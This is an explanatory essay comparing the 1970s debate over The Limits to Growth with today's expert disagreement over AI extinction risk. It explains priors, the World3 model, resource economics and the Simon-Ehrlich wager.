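# Economists against system modelers in the 1970s, and economists and forecasters against AI researchers today

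## Who disagreed in the two disputes, and about what?

Twice in the past half-century, experts have split along professional lines over whether humanity was heading for disaster. In the 1970s, ecologists and computer modelers warned that population and industry would outgrow what the planet could support and then collapse, while most economists expected rising prices and new techniques to replace whatever became scarce. In the present dispute, many AI specialists take seriously the chance that AI will kill everyone, forecasters with strong records put that chance much lower, and most academic economists expect AI's effects on the economy to stay within the historical range. The resemblance suggests that people in both disputes may have drawn their conclusions mostly from the starting assumptions of their fields and little from the evidence. Judging that explanation requires knowing who the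 parties were, what each of them claimed, and what a "starting assumption" is.

### Modelers, ecologists and economists in the 1970s

The earlier dispute centred on *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy industrialists, scientists and other professionals, sponsored the study. Its chief conclusion was that if the trends in population, industrialization, pollution, food production and resource depletion continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. *The Limits to Growth* also argued that people could still alter these trends and reach a stable state, and that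 the sooner they began, the better their chances would be.

Their method came from Jay Forrester. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), he arrived at MIT in 1939 as a graduate student in electrical engineering, worked on automatic control, built computers, and in 1956 moved to the university's management school. There he explained waves of hiring and layoffs by feedback: managers reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales and inventory, so the firm overshot its target. He called the approach system dynamics, meaning computer simulation of stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays, and applied it first to companies, then to cities, and in 1970 to the whole world. Dennis Meadows, his former student, and Randers both took doctorates in management at MIT. The core of the group therefore came from engineering and management rather than ecology,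 though Donella Meadows was closer to the life sciences. Webb's *Donella (Hager) Meadows ’63* (2001) recalled that she had a degree in chemistry and a doctorate in biophysics before she spent four years working with Forrester.

Ecologists had reached a similar conclusion earlier, by different reasoning. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterfly populations, predicted dire consequences from human population growth in *The Population Bomb* (1968). Garrett Hardin, an ecologist and microbiologist, published his essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" the same year. John Holdren belongs with them mainly because he wrote the textbook *Ecoscience* with Paul and Anne Ehrlich. Harvard Kennedy School's *John Holdren* lists degrees in aeronautics and a doctorate that included plasma physics. The ecologists reasoned from populations that outgrow their food supply, while Forrester reasoned from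 control systems that respond too late. The two groups were only partly independent, so their agreement supports the conclusion less than it otherwise would. *The Limits to Growth* acknowledged that people with a global, long-term outlook had been reaching similar conclusions for decades.

Among the economists, Robert Solow, Carl Kaysen and Wilfred Beckerman replied early. Julian Simon joined later, betting Ehrlich in 1980 that a basket of metals would get cheaper. Their common argument, as Project Syndicate (2022) summarizes it, was that when a resource grows scarce its price rises, users economize or switch to something else, and inventors look for cleaner or cheaper methods. Their tone was often rough. Beckerman called the book "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense" and, according to Purvis, in *The Limits to Growth*, devoted his inaugural lecture at University College London to attacking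 it. Kaysen's essay in *Foreign Affairs* had a title about a computer that cried wolf. The modelers' side showed distrust too. Solow (1973), in *Is the end of the world at hand?*, quoted an interview in which Forrester, his colleague at MIT, imagined a team of a hundred gifted people to study the world's problems and added that "we should take care to keep out representatives of the social sciences".

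Some economists were exceptions. Jan Tinbergen took ecological dangers seriously, and in *An Economist's Concern with Ecological Threats* he asked ecologists how far they would cut a very high estimate of the world's maximum food production. The best-known jibe at the profession, that only a madman or an economist believes in endless physical growth on a finite planet, probably came from an economist too. Economics Observatory notes that it is widely attributed to Kenneth Boulding, a former president of the American Economic Association.

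The disagreement was narrower than the abuse made it look. Gordon (1976), in *Limits to the Growth Debate*, thought it incontrovertible that economic growth has ultimate limits, but called it "unproven and unprovable" that stringent physical limits were imminent. The two sides disagreed about how near the limits were and whether societies would notice and adjust soon enough.

Contemporaries already suspected that people's positions depended on their profession. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, concluded that reactions at the symposium that launched the book in Washington on 2 March 1972 had "rested primarily upon intuition and professional prejudice". Environmentalists welcomed the study as hard evidence for what they had long maintained. Businessmen doubted that anyone had shown growth must stop. Economists rejected the book as one more version of Malthus, the English economist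 who had argued around 1800 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Hecox added that very few of these people had read the book carefully. He was an economist himself, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as one camp's complaint about another. Coddington (1973), in *Professor Beckerman in Perspective*, similarly argued that Beckerman's optimism depended on "unstated acts of faith" about how politics and the economy work.

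### Forecasters, AI researchers and economists today

The parties to the AI dispute have not all answered the same question, so they are harder to compare than those in the 1972 dispute.

One group is the superforecasters, generalists who have been measured as highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, typically on questions that resolve fairly soon. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited about 170 people to debate 59 questions. Half were superforecasters and half were subject experts from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. Participants first forecast alone, then conferred with others of their own type, then argued in mixed groups and submitted new forecasts. A "domain expert" here is someone the organizers chose for specialist knowledge of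 a risk, who need not be an AI researcher.

For AI, the tournament's participants estimated extinction risk, the probability that all humans die by a stated date. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the average estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI domain experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, so they disagree mainly about what such systems would do and how well people would cope with them.

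AI researchers have mostly given their views in surveys and public statements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper that argues for a global halt, cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans on all tasks. This figure is not directly comparable to the tournament's, because it covers more than extinction and assumes that such AI arrives. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio spoke in 2023 of a twenty percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", which is not directly comparable either, because a catastrophe can leave most people alive.

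AI researchers also disagree with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) were the least concerned about catastrophe.

Academic economists have usually asked instead how far AI will raise output, productivity and wages, and what it will do to jobs. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, for example, has estimated AI's contribution to productivity over a decade. An economist who forecasts modest growth has not given a probability of extinction. The two subjects are related, since AI too weak to push growth outside its historical range would probably be too weak to overpower humanity, but someone could expect ordinary growth for twenty years and disaster afterwards. The AI dispute therefore contains two disagreements, one between superforecasters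 and specialists about extinction and another between economists and many people in AI about growth.

### What a prior is, and what evidence does to it

A prior is how likely someone holds a claim to be before weighing a given piece of evidence. Suppose that a warning light comes on in a car, and that the driver and a mechanic both wonder whether the engine has a serious fault. The driver thinks of all the cars on the road and starts at 1%. The mechanic thinks of the cars that customers bring to the garage and starts at 20%. Both know that the light comes on in 90 of every 100 cars with a serious fault and in 9 of every 100 sound ones. Dividing 90 by 9 gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Here it is 10. The rule for combining the two is short:

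posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The driver's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, and the mechanic's go from 1:4 to 10:4, about 71%. They saw the same light, agreed on what it means and made no arithmetic mistakes, but they still disagree badly. If a second, independent sign of equal strength appears, such as a knocking noise, the driver's probability rises to about 50% and the mechanic's to about 96%. Enough strong evidence brings them together, while a sign with a likelihood ratio near 1 barely changes either estimate.

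Each of them started from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The problem here came entirely from the choice of reference class. The driver's class fits a car still on the road better, because most cars that come into the garage already have something wrong with them.

A prior can therefore contain a good deal of evidence from earlier cases. Economists who compared *The Limits to Growth* to Malthus's work were placing it in a reference class of past warnings about growth, which they believed had a poor record. Nordhaus (1992) made the same comparison twenty years later in *Lethal Model 2*, describing the anti-growth movement as the latest peak in a long cycle of pessimism that began with Malthus. One can fairly question whether a computer study of the whole planet belongs in that class, but a person who puts it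 there is not ignoring evidence.

### How the members of a field come to share a prior

A disciplinary prior is a starting assumption that members of a field share through training, method or selection into the field. Training is the most familiar source. According to a University of California memorial, for example, Hardin learned about the problems of overpopulation from the ecologist W. C. Allee as a student in Chicago, long before he wrote about the subject.

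Researchers who choose a method for its convenience may come to expect the outcomes it represents easily, whoever taught them. Forrester designed his technique to show what feedback and delay do to a system, so it represents overshoot easily, whereas equations centered on prices make adjustment easy to represent.

Opinions can also lead people to choose a field. Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) traces his interest in environmentalism to his boyhood in New Jersey, when, long before his doctorate in entomology, he noticed that butterflies were becoming fewer. If many ecologists have a similar history, then ecology attracts worried people as well as making people worried. The survey finding about AI safety fits both explanations. The arguments for danger may persuade researchers who study them, or researchers who already feel uneasy may seek out the arguments.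 Telling these apart would require asking the same people before and after they entered the field, which a single survey of established experts cannot do.

### Four tests of the thesis

If disciplinary priors drove the two disputes, a person's field should predict their opinion. Hecox's account of the symposium fits this prediction, although he relied on press reports. The thesis would be weaker if economists and ecologists who had studied the same material gave widely overlapping answers, or if politics or temperament predicted the answers better than profession did. A correlation between field and opinion proves little by itself, because a field gives its members knowledge as well as assumptions, and one group may disagree with another because it knows more about the subject.

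The thesis also implies that new evidence should leave opinion roughly where it was. A few years after publication, an interviewer asked Dennis Meadows whether he still expected the limits soon, and he answered that "nothing has happened to alter any of the basic ideas". The New York Review of Books article that quotes him argues that the food and oil shortages of the time had almost nothing to do with the difficulties he and his co-authors feared. If so, the shortages had a likelihood ratio near 1, and neither side had a reason to change its view. A useful test needs evidence that both sides accept as relevant, preferably before they know the result. If they then revised their views by about as much as the evidence warrants, that would count against the thesis, even if they still disagreed somewhat.

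Another charge is that a method builds in its answer. Hecox reports that critics of the MIT study found its methodology uncomfortably similar to the authors' preconceptions. Some dependence on assumptions is unavoidable, and the authors themselves defined a model as "an ordered set of assumptions about a complex system". A forecaster has the same problem if they start from the base rate of human extinction, which has never happened, and arrive at a low probability. To test the charge, one can give a method inputs that the opposing camp considers reasonable. If it then produces that camp's answer, it did not fix the result in advance. Agreement between two quite different methods working from the same facts would also count against the charge.

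Finally, if a discipline has its own prior, that prior should affect its members' views on more than one question. Economists who doubted collapse in 1972 and doubt an AI catastrophe now should also be less worried than natural scientists about other large dangers, such as climate change. If the fields changed sides from question to question as the evidence differed, that would count heavily against the thesis. Consistency is harder to interpret, because a profession that always expects people to adapt in time may be stubborn, or it may have noticed that they usually do. Only the record of its forecasts can help to decide which.

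## Why did modelers expect overshoot and economists substitution?

In the 1970s, both the modelers and the economists could support their expectations with equations, and each side's conclusions followed from its assumptions. A good deal of experience supported each set of assumptions.

### The five sectors of World3

World3, the system-dynamics model behind *The Limits to Growth*, has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Each contains stocks, which are quantities that accumulate like water in a tank, and flows that fill or drain them. Births add to the stock of people and deaths reduce it. Investment adds to the stock of industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, and wear reduces it. The stock of nonrenewable resources can only fall. The computer moves from 1900 to 2100 in short steps, and at each step it calculates

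new level = old level + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

and then uses the new levels to set the next flows.

Two reinforcing loops drive the growth. A larger population has more babies, who grow up and have babies of their own. More capital yields more output, and people invest part of that output in still more capital. Around 1970, world population was growing by 2.1% a year, which doubles it in 33 years, and industrial output had recently grown by 7% a year, which doubles it in ten. Industry also supplies farms with tractors and fertilizer, uses up resources and emits pollution, and the pollution lowers harvests and life expectancy. The modelers combined all raw materials into one resource and all long-lived pollutants into one pollutant, because they wanted to show the general pattern of behavior, not to forecast particular years.

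World3 tracks stocks with strict bookkeeping, but most of the model is looser. American Scientist reported, after its columnist rewrote the program line by line, that only 33 of about 150 equations describe levels and flows. The rest describe influences, such as the effect of health services on life expectancy, and the model needs more than 400 constants and starting values. The modelers also had to decide how influences combine. For life expectancy, they multiplied the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding, so a failure in one could outweigh success in the others. Adding the effects would have made a single failure less harmful.

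The MIT team thought the exact numbers mattered little, because changing them usually moved the date of a collapse without preventing it. But in a review that Gordon quotes, Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker of Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, called the results "very sensitive to particular assumptions about highly uncertain and ill-defined relationships". Both judgments can be correct, because the model may still collapse after large changes in its constants, while that result depends on which relationships the modelers included.

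### Why delay turns growth into overshoot

*Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004), which updates the 1972 book, names three conditions that together produce overshoot: rapid growth, a limit, and a late or mistaken response to the limit. World3 contains many delays. A newborn takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for up to seventy years after family size falls to replacement level. Some carcinogens take up to twenty years to cause detectable illness. Factories take years to build and last for decades, and nobody can quickly turn an oil refinery into a hospital.

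A delay does more harm when growth is faster. Suppose that pollution grows by 7% a year and its effects become visible after twenty years. By the time people notice the damage, they are emitting nearly four times as much as when they caused it. If pollution grew by 1% a year, emissions would be only 22% higher after the same delay. Pollution can also keep building up after people start to cut emissions. In the team's simulation of the insecticide DDT, the world phases out its use between 1970 and 2000, but the amount in fish keeps rising for more than ten years and does not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

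Overshoot need not end in collapse. If the environment recovers quickly, population and industry swing above and below the limit and then settle. Collapse requires what the 2004 update calls erosion, in which overuse lowers the limit itself. When cattle eat grass down to the roots, wind and rain carry away the exposed soil, and less grass grows the next year. World3 contains several loops of this kind. In one, hungry people farm the land harder and neglect its upkeep, which lowers later harvests and makes them hungrier.

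### How growth ends in the standard run and with doubled resources

In the standard run, the modelers assumed no great change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked since 1900. They also assumed that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. About 95% of the original stock is still in the ground in 1970, and nothing seems wrong. As people and factories multiply, they use up the rich deposits and need more capital to extract each further ton, which leaves less capital for new factories. Eventually investment is too low to replace worn-out machines, and industry shrinks. Farms lose their fertilizer and fuel, and clinics lose their supplies. Population keeps rising for a while because of its age structure, and then hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

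Because they might have underestimated the resources, the modelers ran World3 again with twice as much. Industry grew for longer and reached a higher peak, but it emitted more pollution than the environment could absorb. Deaths from pollution and lack of food ended the growth. The few extra years of expansion also consumed most of the added resources.

A short formula explains why a doubled stock buys so little time. Let s be the number of years that a stock would last at the current rate of use, and let r be the yearly growth rate of use. After t years of growth, people have used (e^(rt) − 1)/r times the current year's amount. The stock runs out when this equals s, which gives

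t = ln(1 + rs)/r

where ln is the natural logarithm. With s = 100 and r = 3%, the supply lasts ln(4)/0.03, or about 46 years. Five times the stock lasts ln(16)/0.03, or about 92 years. The stock grew fivefold and its lifetime only doubled, because growing use consumes most of the stock in the last few decades. The 1972 book applied the formula to known reserves of nineteen materials, of which these are five:

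| Material | Years at constant use | Growth of use per year | Years at growing use | Years at growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Aluminum | 100 | 6.4% | 31 | 55 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |
| Coal | 2,300 | 4.1% | 111 | 150 |

The authors did not offer these figures as forecasts, and wrote that actual availability would also depend on ore grades, costs, mining technology and substitution. But the table illustrates their main point well, which is that arguments about the size of the stock hardly matter if use does keep growing exponentially.

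The same reasoning explains the runs in which the modelers added technology. When they doubled resources and cut the virgin materials needed per unit of output by three quarters, pollution ended growth. When they also cut pollution per unit of output by three quarters, a food shortage ended growth. Doubling farm yields as well brought back the pollution crisis, because industrial output soon quadrupled. With perfect birth control added, the model still produced crises in land, resources and pollution before 2100.

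Each of these improvements was large, but each happened once, around 1975, while growth continued every year. An industry growing at 7% cancels a fourfold improvement in about twenty years. *The Limits to Growth* explained that World3 had no general variable for technology because inventions affect different parts of the economy in different ways. The modelers therefore entered each one by hand. This was a reasonable way to study a particular invention, but technical progress in general had been continuing for two centuries, and representing it this way biased the comparison towards collapse. Critics at the University of Sussex later developed this complaint.

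World3 can also produce lasting growth. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004) includes a run that removes all physical limits by assuming that technology has unlimited potential, works almost instantly, costs nothing and never fails. In that run, industrial output in 2080 is thirty times its 2000 level, pollution is an eighth of its 2000 level, and population peaks near nine billion. The book treats this result as an impossible utopia, partly because replacing the world's buildings and machines takes decades. The run shows that World3's equations do not lead to collapse under every assumption. It is a poor test of the economists' position, though, because few economists thought that technology was free or instantaneous.

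### Carrying capacity and the impact equation

Ecologists reached overshoot through the idea of carrying capacity, the largest population that an environment can support indefinitely. Their simplest equation for it is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/C)

where N is the population, C the carrying capacity and r the growth rate when there is plenty of room. As N approaches C, the term in brackets approaches zero and growth stops smoothly. G. Evelyn Hutchinson, an ecologist at Yale, changed one detail in 1948. He let growth depend on how crowded the environment had been some time earlier, as it does when animals eat today what they needed to leave for next year. The population now rises past C before it settles, provided that r multiplied by the delay in years exceeds about 0.37. At 2% growth with a twenty-year delay the product is 0.4, just over the line, and at 7% it is 1.4. An ecologist and a control engineer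 could therefore expect overshoot for the same mathematical reason.

Deer and goats provided real examples of overshoot. Without predators, they often overgraze their range and destroy the vegetation, so the land can support fewer of them afterwards. The analogy with people is weaker than it looks, because deer cannot raise the carrying capacity of their range, while farmers had been raising the earth's for centuries. To expect the same of people, ecologists needed some reason to think that raising it would become harder.

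In a 1971 *Science* article, "Impact of Population Growth", Ehrlich and Holdren gave a reason to expect overshoot. They wrote environmental impact as I = P × F, where P is population and F is the impact per person. They argued that F tends to rise with P, since a larger population must turn to poorer ores and worse land. Figures in *The Limits to Growth* illustrate this tendency. To raise world food production by 34% between 1951 and 1966, farmers increased their yearly spending on tractors by 63%, investment in nitrate fertilizer by 146% and use of pesticides by 300%.

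The impact equation later became better known in a form that splits F in two:

I = P × A × T

Here A is affluence, or output per person, and T is the impact of each unit of output, which depends on technology. When quantities multiply, their growth rates roughly add. In the late 1960s, population was growing by 2% a year and industrial output per person by 5%. At those rates, impact grows by about 7% a year unless T falls. To keep impact constant, engineers would have to cut T by about 7% every year, halving it each decade.

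T is impact divided by output, so the equation is true by definition and cannot show that impact must rise. But it implies that an optimist must believe T can fall for as long as output grows, and about as fast. Ehrlich and Holdren thought this very unlikely. Most economists thought T had no fixed course, because it would depend on what pollution and materials cost.

### What rising prices do

In the depletion formula, a hundred-year supply never runs out if use falls by 1% a year instead of growing by 3%, because all future use adds up to no more than the supply. The result depends on r, the growth rate of use, and economists replied that people change r when prices rise.

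Suppose copper becomes harder to mine and its price doubles. People can respond to the price without foreseeing a global shortage or caring about one. Builders use thinner pipes or switch to plastic, and telephone companies look for other ways to carry a signal. Scrap dealers collect old wire that they used to throw away. Prospectors search in remote places, and mining companies reopen deposits that were too poor to mine profitably. This last response matters for the table above because "reserves" are only the ore that geologists have found and that firms can mine profitably at current prices, so a higher price turns some unprofitable ore into reserves.

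Gordon accused the MIT study of neglecting how prices allocate scarce resources. The criticism was only partly fair. In a separate simulation of chromium, the team did let the price rise, and consumers economized and switched to other metals. Chromium lasted 125 years, compared with 95 years under the simple formula, and doubling the reserves added only another 20 years. But World3 itself combines all materials into a single resource, so it could not represent a shift from copper to aluminum, the kind of substitution economists thought most common.

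Economists also had data. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), a study for Resources for the Future, Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse examined whether raw materials had become harder to obtain as the United States used up its best deposits. They measured the labor and capital used per unit of output in farming, mining, forestry and fishing from 1870 to 1957. For these industries together, the amount needed per unit fell by more than half. For minerals, where depletion should have shown most clearly, it fell by about three-quarters. It rose only in forestry. Better techniques had more than made up for poorer deposits, even as the economy grew rapidly.

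This was strong evidence against the view that depletion was already making materials more expensive, but much weaker evidence against the modelers. In their chromium simulation, improvements in mining keep the price low for decades before it climbs slowly and then very fast. Falling costs up to 1957 were therefore about as likely if a collapse was coming late as if none was coming. An economist could fairly answer that a theory is hard to test if it predicts good news until shortly before the disaster, but this does not show that the theory is false.

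### Hotelling's rule and the price of a distant shortage

The modelers' strongest point was delay, but economists had a theory of why markets might react early, published in 1931 by the American economist and statistician Harold Hotelling. A mine owner can sell a ton of ore now and put the profit in a bank, or leave the ore in the ground and sell it later. If the interest rate is 5% and the profit on a ton is $10, the owner will wait only if next year's expected profit is at least $10.50. If owners expect less, they sell more now, which lowers the present price and raises the later price by leaving less ore to sell. The market settles when the profit per ton rises at the rate of interest, a result known as Hotelling's rule.

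It implies that a shortage fifty years away affects prices today. If owners expect a profit of $115 a ton in fifty years, at 5% interest they will not sell now for a profit of less than about $10. The higher price leads users to economize half a century before the shortage. But this early warning depends on the owners' foresight and patience. At 10% interest, the same future shortage adds only about $1 to the present price. Owners who fear confiscation will sell quickly whatever price they expect later, and a government that caps prices removes the warning altogether.

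Pollution is a harder case for the economists. Nobody owns the air, so nobody gains by saving its capacity to absorb waste, and no price rises as that capacity runs out. Economists knew this, and their usual remedy was a tax on emissions. But a tax comes only after scientists have detected the harm and politicians have agreed to act, and these are the delays the modelers had in mind. The economists' argument is therefore a good reply to the standard run, where resources run out, but a much weaker one to the run with doubled resources, where pollution causes the damage.

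Hotelling also did not think that markets always conserve enough. According to *Solow on Hotelling* (2010), Solow gave his lecture "The Economics of Resources or the Resources of Economics" as a tribute to Hotelling, who died in December 1973, during the oil embargo. Dissent's *Mill, Malthus, and Growth Without End* recounts that Solow began with a passage reporting the feeling that minerals and forests were "too cheap for the good of future generations". Hotelling had written it in 1931, though it could have come from an environmentalist of Solow's day. Solow went on to argue that the seriousness of exhaustion depends mainly on how fast technology improves and how easily labor and capital can replace resources.

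### When can capital replace a resource?

In 1974 Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal made the question of replacement precise in papers for the *Review of Economic Studies*. Their tool was the production function, an equation for how much an economy can make from given inputs. With capital K and a resource R, a common version is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

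Y is output, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If the resource becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms use roughly 5% less of the resource per unit of capital when σ is 0.5 and almost 20% less when σ is 2. "Constant elasticity" means that σ stays the same however scarce the resource becomes. This is a strong assumption, and much of the dispute depends on it.

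When σ is above 1, the economy can do without the resource. If σ = 2 and a = ½, for example, the equation becomes Y = (½√K + ½√R)². With 100 units of each input, output is 100. If the resource disappears, output falls to 25. The economy can still invest some of that output in capital, and once it has 400 units of capital, output is back to 100 without any of the resource.

When σ is below 1, capital cannot sustain output as the resource runs out. With σ = ½ and the same a, the equation becomes Y = 2/(1/K + 1/R). Output is again 100 when both inputs are 100. If R falls to 10, output drops to about 18, and even infinite capital would raise it only to 20. Each unit of the resource can yield at most two units of output. If the ground holds a hundred years' supply at the current rate of use, total future output cannot exceed two hundred years of present output. In the long run production must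 fall towards zero, however much people invest and however well they set prices.

In the boundary case, σ = 1, the equation becomes Y = K^α × R^β, where α is capital's share of income and β is the resource's share. (Labor stays constant and receives the rest.) Output is zero without the resource, so people must stretch the stock over infinite time by using less each year. Solow showed that they can do this and still keep consumption constant forever if α is larger than β. If they add a fixed amount of capital each year, they can hold output steady while resource use falls in proportion to K^(−α/β). Total resource use is then finite only if α is larger than β.

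Capital's share of income has usually been several times that of natural resources, so the condition looks easy to meet. But the equation assumes that technology lets capital replace nearly all of the resource. With shares of 30% and 5%, for example, an economy that doubles its capital can maintain its output with one sixty-fourth of the resource. Another doubling reduces the need to about one part in 4,000. The equation sets no limit on output per ton of material, which ecologists and some economists considered physically absurd. Solow also assumed a constant population and machines that never wear out. If a fixed fraction of capital wears out each year, as in World3, constant consumption becomes impossible without technical progress, because the growing stock of machines eventually needs more upkeep than the economy can produce.

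Stiglitz added technical progress and population growth, again with σ = 1. Consumption per person can then last if the yearly rate of technical progress exceeds the resource's share times the rate of population growth. With a share of 5% and population growing by 2% a year, progress of just over 0.1% a year is enough. Progress can help even when σ is below 1 if it keeps raising the output from each unit of the resource, which lowers T in the impact equation. If output per unit rises by 1% a year and total output stays constant, resource use falls by 1% a year, and a supply that would last a hundred years at the current rate of use never runs out. If total output grows by 3% a year, output per unit has to rise by 4% a year for the same result.

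These results show only what an economy could do. Dasgupta and Heal found that if people value future welfare less than their own, the best plan by their own standards can let consumption decline towards zero, even when consumption could be held constant. Solow acknowledged in *An Almost Practical Step toward Sustainability* (1992), a lecture for Resources for the Future, that using up nonrenewable resources is compatible with sustainability only if society replaces them with something else. Substitution in this sense requires saving and investment, so it may not happen even where it is technically possible.

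### Where the two arguments conflict

Economists and modelers could both accept that exponential growth can exhaust a large stock and that people react to prices. They disagreed about the size of σ, especially for materials in general rather than one metal at a time, and about whether substitution and new techniques would arrive before the damage became irreversible.

The size of σ is partly a question for geologists and engineers. Gordon referred doubters to "The Age of Substitutability", a 1976 article in *Science* by H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who argued that industry could run on common and almost inexhaustible materials if it had enough energy. *The Limits to Growth* quoted the geologist Thomas Lovering, who took the opposite view. He calculated that extracting metal from ordinary granite would leave at least 2,000 units of waste for each unit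 of metal, and doubted that cheap energy would reduce the cost by much. Economic statistics could not settle the question, because they showed how firms responded to moderate price changes while resources were still plentiful. σ might be well above 1 under those conditions and far below 1 once a resource is nearly gone.

σ also depends on how much time there is to substitute. A power station that burns oil needs oil until its owner converts or replaces it, so the elasticity may be close to zero over two years and above 1 over thirty. Which figure matters depends on how far ahead people are warned of scarcity. In the 2004 version of the standard run, by Meadows, Randers and Meadows, the world starts the century with enough resources for sixty years at the current rate of use. Twenty years later, growth has reduced this to thirty years' supply, and investment in industry no longer keeps up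 with wear. An economist who expected easy substitution over thirty years and a modeler who expected only twenty years' notice could both have been right, and the economy would still have overshot.

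## Which 1970s forecasts came true?

Researchers can check some 1970s forecasts against what happened because their deadlines have passed. Other forecasts concern the middle of this century, so researchers can only check whether the world has followed the predicted path so far. Much of the disagreement over who was right comes from treating these two kinds of forecast alike. The failure of Ehrlich's famine forecasts does not refute World3, and World3 could still be wrong about a later collapse even if it matches the data up to 2000 well.

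### The famines that Ehrlich expected

Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. In the 1970s, he wrote, "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever emergency programs governments began. The forecast was clear and gave a date, but it was wrong. The decade did have famines in the Sahel and Ethiopia, in Bangladesh in 1974, and in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, but together they come to a few million, roughly a hundredth of what Ehrlich expected.

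The food energy available per person grew between 1970 and 2000, though more and more slowly, according to the United Nations figures used in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner 2008). World grain output per person rose by only a few percent over those years and peaked in the 1980s, but meat output per person grew by 40%, and grain output per person in developing countries by about 20%. The world's death rate also fell quickly. Farmers increased food output largely with new varieties of wheat and rice, more fertilizer and more irrigation. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

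Ehrlich later defended the book partly by pointing to deaths from chronic hunger and the diseases it worsens, which add up to a much larger number over several decades. Average food supply does not reflect these deaths, because it does not show who gets the food. But chronic hunger was already common when he wrote, and he had predicted something new and much worse.

His mistake counts against the ecologists who agreed with him about the 1970s, but hardly against World3. In the model's standard run, food per person keeps rising through the end of the century, and Turner found that the run's figure for 2000 was within about 5% of the observed one.

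### What *The Limits to Growth* did and did not predict

Critics have often blamed *The Limits to Growth* for a forecast it did not make. Many readers took its table of reserves to mean that petroleum and copper would be gone by the early 1990s. Turner traces the mistake to a 1972 review in the *New York Times* by three economists, Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross. By 2002 even the United Nations Environment Programme was repeating the claim that the book had predicted collapse by 2000. Critics who quoted the table usually left out the column that assumed reserves five times as large. The book's standard run also shows industry growing into the twenty-first century.

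*The Limits to Growth* included some simple dated projections. It projected a population of about seven billion in thirty years, and the world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000. It also projected that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the measured level was about 369. The carbon dioxide projection overstated the increase since 1970 by about a quarter, which is still respectable for 1972, when few people outside atmospheric science were tracking the gas.

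### The wager over five metals

Julian Simon offered to bet the pessimists that the price of any raw material they chose would fall by any date they chose more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted, with John Holdren and John Harte, an ecologist at Berkeley. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On 29 September 1980 the two sides drew up an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each metal, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him.

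According to Human Progress, a website that favors Simon's views, he had first proposed a stake of $10,000 and then cut it, which annoyed his opponents. *Better lucky than good* describes the bet as a short sale by Simon, meaning he in effect sold metals he did not own and hoped to buy them back for less. He could win at most $1,000, and only if the metals became free, while his possible loss was unlimited.

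By September 1990 all five metals had become cheaper in real terms. The basket cost about $424 in 1980 dollars, and Ehrlich's side paid Simon $576.07. Prices fell partly for reasons economists would have expected, such as telephone companies replacing copper wire with glass fiber. But tin fell largely because an international cartel that had been propping up its price ran out of money in 1985. The starting date also helped Simon, since commodity prices had risen sharply in the 1970s and a deep recession followed soon after the bet.

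The result clearly contradicted the view that metals would become scarce in the 1980s, but it was weaker evidence about the long run. According to Econlib, Simon always admitted he could lose, so even on his own theory a fall in price was likely rather than certain. If his theory made a fall 70% likely and Ehrlich's made it 40% likely (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio would be 1.75. An observer who initially gave Simon's theory a 50% chance of being right should then have raised that only to about 64%.

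### Would Ehrlich have won in other decades?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet from every possible starting year, using prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year bets and 59.5% of the 84 twenty-five-year bets. The decade of the actual bet was among the fifteen worst for him, and his best ran from 1998 to 2008. Kiel and colleagues concluded that Simon had been lucky. They worked in an economics department, so this is a case of economists publishing a result that embarrassed their profession's best-known optimist.

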